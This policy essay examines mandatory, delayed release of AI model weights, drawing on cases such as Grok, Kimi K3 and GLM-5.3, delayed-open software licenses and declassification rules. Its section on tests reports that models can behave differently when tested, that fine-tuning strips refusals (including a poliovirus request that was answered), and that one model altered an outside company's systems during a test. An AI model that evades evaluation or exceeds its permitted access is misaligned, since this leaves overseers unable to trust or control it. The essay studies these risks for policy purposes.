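The lack of misuse is more likely to mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous than that the delay worked, because the copy was free to download and caused no known disaster either. GPT-2 therefore shows that a company can release a model in stages and keep to the plan, but it provides little evidence about whether a delay prevents harm.

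### xAI's older Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to publishing the weights of retired flagship models. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's Grok AI goes open source*, the first Grok launched as a closed model, available only through a $16-a-month subscription to the social network X. In March 2024 Musk promised to open it, and xAI published the weights six days later. Rivalry probably motivated him more than safety, since he had just sued OpenAI for abandoning its commitment to openness.

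The public didn't get quite the same model that subscribers had been using. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that the published file was a base model that xAI hadn't fine-tuned for any particular task. Running it probably required about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. The Apache 2.0 license, though, lets people use, change and sell what they download.

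xAI attached more conditions to the next release. Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported that the company had published that model and planned to publish Grok 3 in roughly six months. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* describes a license that allowed free use for research and non-commercial projects, put conditions on commercial use, and banned using the model to train other large models. A competitor could therefore study the weights but couldn't legally use them to build a better model. Musk called the model Grok 2.5, while the download page called it Grok 2.

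Grok 3 launched in February 2025, so Musk's promise gave xAI a twelve-month exclusive period. When the date arrived, someone asked him on X whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that this answer fulfilled the pledge, although xAI had published nothing. In July, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face. xAI appears not to have released the model by early December.

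xAI has not published Grok 3, which is already almost twice as old as Musk promised it would be at release. Since a typical model loses nearly all its market share within a year, most of the commercial value of releasing it is probably gone. The company has suffered no obvious penalty. It's FOSS points out that Musk has kept some of his promises, and in July he made another, to publish all of X's code after a security review. This time he invited outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matches what X runs, and a release law would need a similar check on weights. However, the new promise has no deadline, because it depends on xAI finishing its own review.

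### Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and announced that the weights would follow by July 27. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a public countdown to that date and listed 230 people signed up to be notified, but gave no reason for the wait. The weights came out on time. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, which is more than most proposals for a release law would require.

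Moonshot had good business reasons to keep its promise. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. A developer with plenty of computing capacity would have lost more and gained less by publishing.

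The short delay gave governments time to test the model. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. They found that the model was well behind the best closed models, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

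This information was useful and arrived before the release, but the British and American agencies had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing. If they had found something alarming on July 23, they could have asked Moonshot to wait and warned defenders, who would have had four days to respond. Testing has to finish much earlier if it is to change the release date rather than only inform the public.

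### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back weights for safety reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would wait two weeks to release the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. The research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise to make the weights public "soon in two weeks".

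The model's hacking ability partly surprised Z.ai. The company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the model's training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it hadn't intended to improve the model's ability to exploit them by so much. A developer that discovers a danger this late has to choose between launching on time and preparing properly, and Z.ai compromised with a short delay.

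Z.ai delayed only the weights of GLM-5.3. Customers could use the model from the first day through Z.ai's API and its subscription for programmers, so the company could still watch for misuse and block accounts during the two-week delay. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model.

Z.ai kept its promise to publish the full weights, which are now on Hugging Face. The model's page there doesn't mention the delay or give the release date, so it can't be used to check whether the delay was exactly two weeks. The page shows 410,074 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions, which other people typically make so that a model will run on cheaper hardware.

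Two weeks was probably too short to protect many people. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, but that figure doesn't measure how many were fixed. Volunteer maintainers were already struggling with the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found that spring. Anthropic's researchers later showed that the stronger controls didn't last either. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the weights after release.

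The delay also didn't settle the argument over whether to publish the model at all. On August 17, three days into the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai had already answered that kind of criticism by calling the model an "open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But it announced no test that GLM-5.3 had to pass before publication, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would have made the company wait longer.

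### Have OpenAI, Anthropic or Google done the same?

None of the three leading American laboratories appears to have released the weights of a retired flagship model from the chatbot era, or promised to. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are separate models designed for open release. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians in the future, without specifying when or which historians.

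Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights would make a later release possible, but Anthropic did not promise to publish them.

The developers that have kept their promises are a poor guide to how others would behave under a mandate. Moonshot and Z.ai attract users and partners by publishing their models, so they would probably have done it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. xAI, which didn't keep its promise to release Grok 3, is a better comparison because it was also selling access to closed models. This is only one case, and Musk is known for missing deadlines, but legislators shouldn't assume that companies with more to lose would be more punctual.

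### Software licenses that open on a set date

Some software companies write delayed release into their licenses. They publish the source code on the first day under a license that restricts how others may use it and states that an open-source license will replace it on a set date. The change is automatic and the company can't cancel it, so others don't have to trust the company to keep its promise.

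The best-known example of delayed open-source release is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. Anyone can read and modify the code, but using it in a live business system normally requires the publisher's permission. Each version becomes open source on a date the publisher chooses, at most four years after publication. The Functional Source License, which the software company Sentry introduced in 2023, forbids only competing products, and each version becomes open source after two years.

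The two-year period runs separately for each version. If a company publishes version 1 in January 2027 and version 2 in July 2027 under the two-year license, version 1 becomes open in January 2029 and version 2 in July 2029. A security fix for version 1 that the company publishes in December 2028 won't become open until December 2030, so people who use version 1 under its open license in 2029 have to write their own fix or accept the restrictions on the company's.

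The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, surveyed delayed release of software in *Delayed Open Source Publication* (2024). It defines the practice as distributing software under a proprietary license first and publishing it under an open one later, according to a plan. An early case is Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. For years its author, Peter Deutsch, released each new version under a license that restricted commercial distribution, then under an open one about a year later. Companies use such delays mainly to stop competitors from selling their work while it is new. The survey is a history of what companies did, so we can't use it to judge how much users gained from the delayed open releases.

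A company can stop offering these terms for future versions, but not for versions it has already released. Cockroach Labs, which makes a database, adopted the Business Source License with a three-year delay in 2019, then moved new versions to a fully proprietary license in 2024. The versions it had already published kept the dates on which they would become open source.

Users don't always wait for the delayed release either. In 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud servers, from an open license to the Business Source License, under which each version becomes open after four years. Within months, competitors had developed the last open version into a rival, OpenTofu, that was ready for general use. The first restricted versions of Terraform won't open until 2027, more than three years after OpenTofu became available.

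AI developers can't simply copy these licenses for secret weights, because someone would still have to hand over the file. The licenses work because everyone already has the code and lacks only the permission.

Another arrangement lets an outside body release the code if the company doesn't. Since 1998 the makers of Qt, a toolkit for building software, have had an agreement with a foundation set up by KDE, a community of open-source developers. If the company stops publishing free versions of Qt for twelve months, the foundation may release the code under a very permissive license. In 2021 the company began giving some updates to paying customers first. It published the first of these, version 5.15.3, under an open license in March 2022, one year after those customers got it. The threat of release seems to have kept the company on schedule without the foundation having to act.

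### Automatic declassification

Government officials can keep a record secret forever by doing nothing. In 1995 President Clinton ordered that classified US records of historical value be declassified automatically once they were 25 years old, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. Under the current version of the rule, from 2009, records are declassified on December 31 of the year they reach that age.

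Even this automatic date slipped. Agencies originally had five years to review their older records and claim exemptions before the rule took effect. They hadn't finished the reviews, so presidents extended the deadline to the end of 2006, more than eleven years after the original order. A regulator might postpone the release of a model for much the same reason.

Agencies can exempt a record from the 25-year rule if it contains any of nine kinds of information. One is information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. Others include spies' identities, codes and code-breaking, and war plans still in effect. Information about the design of nuclear weapons falls under a separate law and is never declassified automatically.

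The exemptions become narrower with time. At 50 years, an exempted record opens unless it would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In extraordinary cases, an agency can ask a panel of officials from several agencies to protect other information. Keeping any record secret beyond 75 years requires the panel's approval. An agency therefore has to make a stronger case for each extension, which is a sensible way to stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent by default.

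An automatic declassification rule with broad exceptions can still leave most pages secret when officials review them first. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, reported that agencies reviewed about 87 million pages of historical records in the 2015 fiscal year and declassified about 37 million, or 42%. These figures include some reviews outside the automatic program, and a page that stays secret may contain only one sensitive sentence.

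Records can remain unavailable to the public after they are declassified. By 2009 the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages to process before the public could see them. A company would create a similar problem if it published a model's weights on time but left out the code needed to run them.

### Patent secrecy orders

The US government can also stop an inventor from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. The inventor then can't get the patent and may be prosecuted for disclosing the invention.

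In peacetime a secrecy order lasts one year, but the government can renew it any number of times if an agency decides that the national interest still requires it. Although every order must be justified again each year, the number in force rose from about 5,100 at the end of the 2010 fiscal year to about 6,000 at the end of 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures.

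The government rarely imposes secrecy orders on patent applications, but it also rarely lifts them. It imposes roughly 100 a year, while the patent office receives around 600,000 applications. The number of orders in force grew by about 75 a year between 2010 and 2022, so agencies must have lifted only a few dozen a year, or less than 1% of the total. In an extreme case, the code-breaker William Friedman applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1933, and the patent office granted it in 2000, long after his death.

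Some of these inventions may still be dangerous after decades, and outsiders can't check. But officials also have more reason to renew an order than to lift it, because people may blame them if an enemy uses the invention, while hardly anyone will notice an unnecessary renewal. A yearly review does little to correct this when the same agency can keep giving the same reason.

A security exception to a release law could last even longer than a patent secrecy order. Few secrecy orders end, even though inventors usually want them lifted so they can get their patents, and can claim compensation from the government for the loss. By contrast, an AI developer whose release the government had postponed would keep selling access to a model that nobody else could copy, so it would have a strong incentive to agree that the model was still too dangerous to publish.

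## How should the delay grow with capability?

The delay should grow with specific dangers found in testing, such as help with making biological weapons, rather than with a model's general ability. Any extension should expire unless an independent panel renews it. Even with these limits, the most powerful models would often stay closed longest, which weakens the rule where concentrated power is worst.

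A legislator could set the delay in five main ways: one term for every model, tiers based on dangerous-capability tests, release once comparable open models exist, release once named defenses are in place, or an indefinite hold above a threshold.

### One term for all models

If every model has the same delay, the regulator only has to check the launch date and count, say, twelve months. Developers have little to dispute, and hosts and defenders know when to be ready.

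Predictable dates also help people who build on open models. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, developers rely on Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. The paper proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so the schedule wouldn't be completely fixed.

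A single delay for all models fails because twelve months is too long for some and too short for others. A model that mainly drafts and translates well could come out sooner without much risk. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus will be just as dangerous a year later, because no one can fix people's vulnerability to a virus the way they can patch software. If legislators set the delay to suit the virus model, the translation model will be obsolete before the public gets it.

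### Tiers set by dangerous-capability tests

Under a tiered rule, the delay depends on what a model can do in tests, for example whether it helps novices make a known pathogen or builds working exploits on its own. The developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator could run the tests. Three published schemes sort models in roughly this way, but none sets a delay in months or requires a developer to publish.

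In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish a green model's weights. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, such as access through an API while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line in biology or cyber, the developer suspends release until the model is re-evaluated.

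The zone depends on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the worst fine-tuning an attacker could manage, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous in 2028 but acceptable in 2031 if defenses improve, so a suspension could end. However, the framework sets no timetable and leaves the classification mainly to the developer.

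Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified testing for models well below that level. This part of their framework would work badly in a release law, because a twelve-month-old model would usually be well below the frontier on its release date and would get the simplified tests even if it had dangerous biological capabilities.

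Özcan and colleagues want openness to grow in proportion to demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would set thresholds and testing methods. A developer could show that a model was below the thresholds by presenting a safety case, which makes precise claims about the model, gives evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claims. A model that crossed a biological or cyber threshold but was useful to science would go only to credentialed researchers. They could download it under rules like those that protect medical data in the UK Biobank, or use it in a sandbox without handling the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to release widely.

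The strictest scheme comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Tier 1 is for learning, Tier 2 for research and development, and Tier 3 for frontier systems. They score each system on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Each score points to a tier, and the system goes in the highest:

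T = max{T_C(C), T_A(A), T_D(D), T_S(S)}.

A model that crossed a biological or cyber threshold would be in Tier 3. The developer couldn't publish its weights, and only vetted organizations could use it. Their identities and activity would be recorded. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body assign the tiers.

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it would put many harmless models in a high tier. On Toh and Jain's 0-to-4 autonomy scale, a system that works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world is at level 3. That pushes it toward Tier 3 even if its other abilities are modest. Frontier models now routinely work this way, so almost all of them could end up in Tier 3, and the scheme sets no date for a model to leave that tier.

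A release law could use the same formula on a smaller scale, setting a separate delay for each tested danger and applying the longest. A model that crossed both the cyber and the biology thresholds would wait out the biology delay, the longer of the two. The disadvantage of any tier is that a few points on a test could add two years to the delay, so everyone with an interest in the release date would argue about those points.

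### Release once comparable open models exist

A parity rule would require a developer to publish a model once people can download one that is just as capable. Models that match overall can differ greatly in hacking or biology, so the regulator would have to remove the refusals from both models and then compare them on each dangerous ability separately.

If the match is good, publication adds almost no uplift. For the same reason, a parity rule can never give the public a more capable model than it can already download. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 150 on some index. The regulator orders the release of a closed model only if it scores 150 or less, so the top downloadable score stays at 150. People may gain a supplier they trust more, but they can't do anything new. If every country adopted the rule and nobody published voluntarily, each would wait for the others and the best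 downloadable model would never improve.

In July 2026 the Washington Post reported that Trump administration officials were discussing a similar framework, which would ease the release of American open models up to the level of the leading Chinese ones. This would have set a ceiling for voluntary releases rather than requiring companies to publish, but both policies depend on comparing American models with Chinese ones.

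Such a ceiling would rise whenever a Chinese company published a better model. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) feared a ceiling that would rise only when officials raised it. He thought the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He also expected officials to raise the ceiling more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively.

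Neither ceiling appears in the publicly known parts of the finished framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that the framework covered only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The same day, officials told companies that the framework might later include open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include open models in its voluntary testing.

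Testing a model before release is much less restrictive than capping it at the level of Chinese models. The cap seems to have been dropped, but the public can't be sure because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

With a ceiling on American models alone, the best Chinese open model would always have been at least as good as the best American one, so anyone who wanted the strongest downloadable model would have had to choose a Chinese one. A mandatory parity rule would have the same problem, and would also let Moonshot or Z.ai set the date for American releases. American developers could keep their models closed indefinitely if the Chinese companies stopped publishing, which is when supporters of a mandate would most want one. If a careless company published something dangerous, other companies would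 have to publish their equivalents too.

### Release once named defenses are in place

Under this rule, the regulator would list the defenses that a model makes necessary and order the model's release once they were in place. It would measure those defenses rather than the model. For a model that finds flaws in browsers, the condition might be that 95% of users have installed the fixes. For one that helps people design viruses, it might be that every large seller of synthetic DNA screens its orders. A cybersecurity or health agency could check these conditions.

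Of the five rules, only this one waits for the absolute danger to fall. It fails when the people who must build the defenses have no reason to hurry. A government that never requires DNA screening would extend the developer's exclusivity for years, and the developer would have little reason to lobby for screening. The list may also miss some dangers, as Marks feared.

A legislator could reduce the first problem by naming an organization responsible for each defense, paying for the work and setting a date by which that organization must explain any delay. A vague condition such as "society is ready" would make these problems worse, because nobody could show that it had been met.

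### An indefinite hold above a threshold

Under an indefinite hold, the regulator tests whether a model exceeds a danger threshold and, if it does, postpones publication with no end date. US officials already make a similar judgment for a different purpose. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered" for government review, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

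A hold gives the strongest protection of the five rules for as long as no one steals or copies the model. But the threshold stays fixed as models improve, so a level that only the best model exceeds in 2028 might be below every new frontier model in 2030. The law would then release nothing people wanted. Lambert's list shows how quickly this can happen. He wrote in July 2026 about models well above GLM-5.2, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

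An agency could raise the threshold, but officials would have as little reason to do so as they have to lift patent secrecy orders.

### An illustration with three models

The models, terms and dates in this illustration are invented. Three developers each launch a model on January 1, 2028. One is an ordinary model that crosses no danger threshold, one is strong enough in cyber to build exploits without help, and one can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The assumptions are:

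- **One term:** twelve months from launch.
- **Tiers:** twelve months for a model that crosses no threshold, 18 for cyber and 36 for biology.
- **Comparable open models:** these arrive after four months for general ability, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and after seven for cyber, the top of the UK estimate that Hedlin cites. The ten months for biology is a guess.
- **Named defenses:** twelve months at least. Software makers and users finish patching after 15 months, and governments finish introducing DNA screening after five years.
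- **Indefinite hold:** twelve months below the thresholds and no date above them.

| Rule | Ordinary model | Strong in cyber | Dangerous in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term for all | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2029 |
| Tiers | January 1, 2029 | July 1, 2029 | January 1, 2031 |
| Comparable open models | May 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 | November 1, 2028 |
| Named defenses | January 1, 2029 | April 1, 2029 | January 1, 2033 |
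| Indefinite hold | January 1, 2029 | no date | no date |

The rules hardly differ for the ordinary model, except that the parity rule releases it within four months. Its developer would lose more revenue under that rule than under the others, though it would already be losing customers to an equally good free model.

The rules differ most on biology. The parity rule releases the biology model more than two years before the tiered rule does, because it ignores how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. If another company has published an equivalent, keeping this one closed no longer protects much. But the comparison could be wrong, and attackers can combine models, so the regulator could treat an open equivalent as a reason to review the delay early rather than to release the model automatically. Automatic release would be more reasonable for cyber, where it is easier to test whether an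 open model is equivalent and patching reduces the danger.

The parity rule's dates depend entirely on other companies. If open developers stopped publishing in 2028, the rule would not produce any of its three dates, while the dates under one term and under tiers would stay the same.

A longer delay also makes a release less useful. Developers typically stop running a model after 16 months, so the tiered rule would release the cyber model at 18 months, after most customers had moved on. If the length of task that the best models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, the newest models would by then handle tasks almost ten times as long as the cyber model could. By the time the biology model was released at 36 months, the newest models would handle tasks about 93 times as long as it could.

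### How far can a legislator trust the tests?

Attackers may use an altered version of the model that evaluators tested. Some open models lose their safeguards within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This doesn't show that the answer would have worked in a laboratory, but it does show that the refusals were gone. Evaluators therefore learn little about a model with public weights by testing whether it refuses.

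Evaluators therefore have to attack the model themselves. Tse and colleagues recommend fine-tuning it for harm, editing its weights and merging it with other models, with full access to its internals. Ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum an attacker could get from it. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge need the same tests. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best of these methods.

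Even a well-designed test is unreliable for models near a threshold. Suppose a model counts as dangerous at 60 points, and test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A model with a true score of 62 would score below 60, and be released without the delay, about 34% of the time. If three teams tested it independently and the regulator used the highest result, that would fall to 4%. But a safe model with a true score of 55 would then be delayed 40% of the time instead of 16%. In practice the teams would probably share some errors, so repeating the test would catch fewer dangerous models than these figures suggest.

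Tse and colleagues point out that models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Experts can also disagree about what the results mean. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies examined specialized design tools and found that they couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level in biology. Both agreed that making a weapon still took substantial expertise, but a regulator who read only the National Academies report would probably choose a shorter delay than one who read only RAND's.

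A model that passes its tests can also become dangerous later, as people train it further and give it better tools. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training method, the design, the tools or the form of release. Once the weights are public, though, a new test is useful only for warning defenders. Tse and colleagues say that if a released model turns out to be in the red zone, the rest of society has to respond.

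A release law has the advantage that the regulator can test a model shortly before its release date instead of at launch, using tools and attack methods that have improved for a year. The regulator can also use the change in the score to set a margin. If the model scored 40 at launch and 50 a year later with better software, it might reach 80 after three more years at that pace. A regulator that considers 60 dangerous should therefore treat the model as dangerous already. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that open models should face a lower threshold than closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody can monitor the results.

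### Release or secrecy when evidence is missing?

Published schemes mostly favor secrecy. If a system hasn't been shown to be safe, Toh and Jain would give it the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier until it has been. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks.

This works for developers who want to publish, because they can't do so without producing the evidence. Under a mandate, a developer that sells access to its model may prefer not to publish. If the weights stayed secret until the evidence was complete, the developer could extend its exclusivity by testing slowly or badly. It would also have a reason to make the model look as dangerous as possible. The regulator would therefore need its own evaluators, and the developer would have to pay them and give them full access to the model.

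How long to wait for those evaluators depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that publishing it would cause serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm, *B* the public benefit lost in each month of delay, and *m* the number of months a reliable test would take. Waiting for the test is worth it if

p × H > m × B.

Suppose the harm would cost $50 billion and each month of delay costs the public $100 million. If the chance of harm is 2%, the regulator should be willing to wait up to ten months. If it is 0.1%, even a one-month wait costs more than it saves. Nobody knows these numbers well, and a pandemic could cost far more than $50 billion. But the calculation suggests that the default should depend on the evidence of danger. If a model has shown no sign of danger and the evaluators just haven't finished, it should be released on time. If earlier tests or the developer's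 own safety rating suggested a serious danger, the regulator should withhold the weights for a limited time while the evaluators finish.

The formula also assumes that the test will eventually settle the question. If it won't, waiting longer brings no new information, and the regulator has to decide whether the model's remaining benefit justifies the risk.

### Does scaling defeat the purpose?

Critics can reasonably say that a delay that grows with capability spares the companies that most need checking, because the most capable models give their owners the most power. If a law required companies to release weaker models after a year but the strongest ones only after three years or never, a company could comply fully while moving further ahead of everyone else.

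People who favor scaling restrictions with capability concede much of this. Toh and Jain write that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands" and that their scheme can manage this cost but not remove it. Özcan and colleagues say that as models improve, the safest course may eventually be to leave most of the world without access to some of them. The main purpose of a release law is to spread power, which was not the main purpose of either scheme.

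The process for scaling the delay can also favor large companies. The US framework shows how this happens, although it isn't a release law. Officials previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They largely left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A company that knows how officials define a dangerous model can prepare for the tests better than a smaller competitor that has to guess.

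One reply is that a powerful model isn't necessarily dangerous. It could be excellent at law, engineering and running a business without helping anyone make a virus, especially if the developer had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. If the delay depended on dangers found in testing instead of general ability, that model would be released on the ordinary date. The ceiling Lambert fears and Toh and Jain's Tier 3 would both hold it back, because they count general ability.

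Developers might eventually be able to remove a model's dangerous abilities and publish the rest. Tse and colleagues describe research that trains selected abilities into separate, removable modules, but so far this has worked only at small scale. It would probably help more with biological misuse than with hacking, because hacking relies on many of the same skills as programming.

### Holds that end

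Expiry dates are the most important protection against permanent holds. A law could limit each hold to six months and then require the weights to be released unless fresh evidence justified a new hold. Each renewal should be harder to get than the last, just as exemptions from US declassification narrow after 50 and 75 years. For the cyber model, the regulator might first cite unpatched browsers. After six months, it might have to show that a large share of users still hadn't updated, and after a year, that some specific system couldn't be fixed in time.

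The agency that orders a hold shouldn't decide whether to renew it. An independent panel could decide instead, with members who include security experts, economists and people who use open models, all with access to the secret evidence. The panel should also hear from someone whose job is to argue for release. Otherwise it might hear only from a security agency that fears blame and a developer that profits from exclusivity, and both would want the hold to continue.

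The panel could keep the tests secret but publish its rules and the general reasons for each decision. When Mitchell asked him about the White House framework, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might need to classify the test itself but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

Vetted outsiders could use the model during a hold. Auditors could look for secret loyalties in it, researchers could study its safety, and legislators could check what officials told them. They could do much of this in a sandbox.

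But access through a list gives power to whoever writes it. The White House framework gives "trusted partners" early access to advanced models, and Axios reported that it was unclear who would qualify. If officials could choose freely, they might favor allies and leave out critics. The law should set published criteria and let the independent panel hear appeals. Even a fair list would do little for ordinary customers, who would still depend on one supplier and pay its prices.

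The law could also put conditions on the developer during a hold. During the government's 30-day review, the White House framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it, according to Axios. Similar conditions during a hold would reduce the developer's private advantage and give it a reason to want the hold to end. They would have to be strict, because a company that could still sell the model to others would lose little by keeping a few employees away from it.

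Together, these measures answer the objection fairly well for cyber risks, where defenders can remove much of the danger and a panel can check whether they have. They don't answer it for a model that helps people make pandemic viruses. An honest panel would probably keep renewing the hold on such a model for years, and outsiders' access during the hold would be their only check on the developer's power.

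## Could a law compel release, and could developers avoid it?

Congress could probably require American developers to publish the weights of future models if it made publication a known condition of a license to sell them. A law covering existing models, or models that a company never sells, would be harder to defend in court and might require the government to compensate developers. Developers could still avoid either law in several ways, and the easiest is to keep their best model in-house.

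### The law in December 2026

The main American and European rules on frontier models restrict release or attach conditions to it. None requires a company to publish weights.

The central US text is the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

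Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to launch more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, regardless of what the order says.

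Officials can delay a release without a new statute, but they would probably need one to compel a release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that even a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one without it. A duty to hand over trade secrets would need authority that is at least as clear.

Open models have mostly stayed outside this system. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported their exemption in August, but officials soon began preparing to add them to the voluntary tests. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. The publication objects that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 is no reason to test that model less than the closed Muse Spark 1.1, which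 had altered an outside company's systems during a test. If the exemption lasted, a release law would widen this gap in testing, because the government might review a closed model before launch but not again before its weights came out.

*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made this request on December 2. This is a much smaller demand than mandatory release.

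### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) added an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

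An older regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, still generally exempts unclassified technology and software from export controls once the public can get it without restrictions on redistributing it. A release law should therefore require a license that lets people redistribute the weights freely. Terms like those xAI attached to Grok 2 could leave a host unsure whether the exemption applied.

A release law could also conflict with an export order. On June 12, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use Mythos 5. If a release law had required Anthropic to publish the model's weights that day, it could not have obeyed both. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model through a website probably isn't an export, because the user never sees the weights, but that access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. The government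 would therefore have a stronger legal case for blocking publication than it had for blocking use by Anthropic's customers, and Congress would have to say which duty comes first.

### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act gives developers a small incentive to publish model weights. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it uses a free and open-source license and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

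This relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI's estimates put Kimi K2.5 just below that threshold and GPT-5 at more than six times the threshold. The developers that a release law would target therefore gain almost nothing under EU law by publishing their weights. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026, early draft) also criticizes the Act for granting the relief without requiring transparency about datasets.

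### When is forced disclosure a taking?

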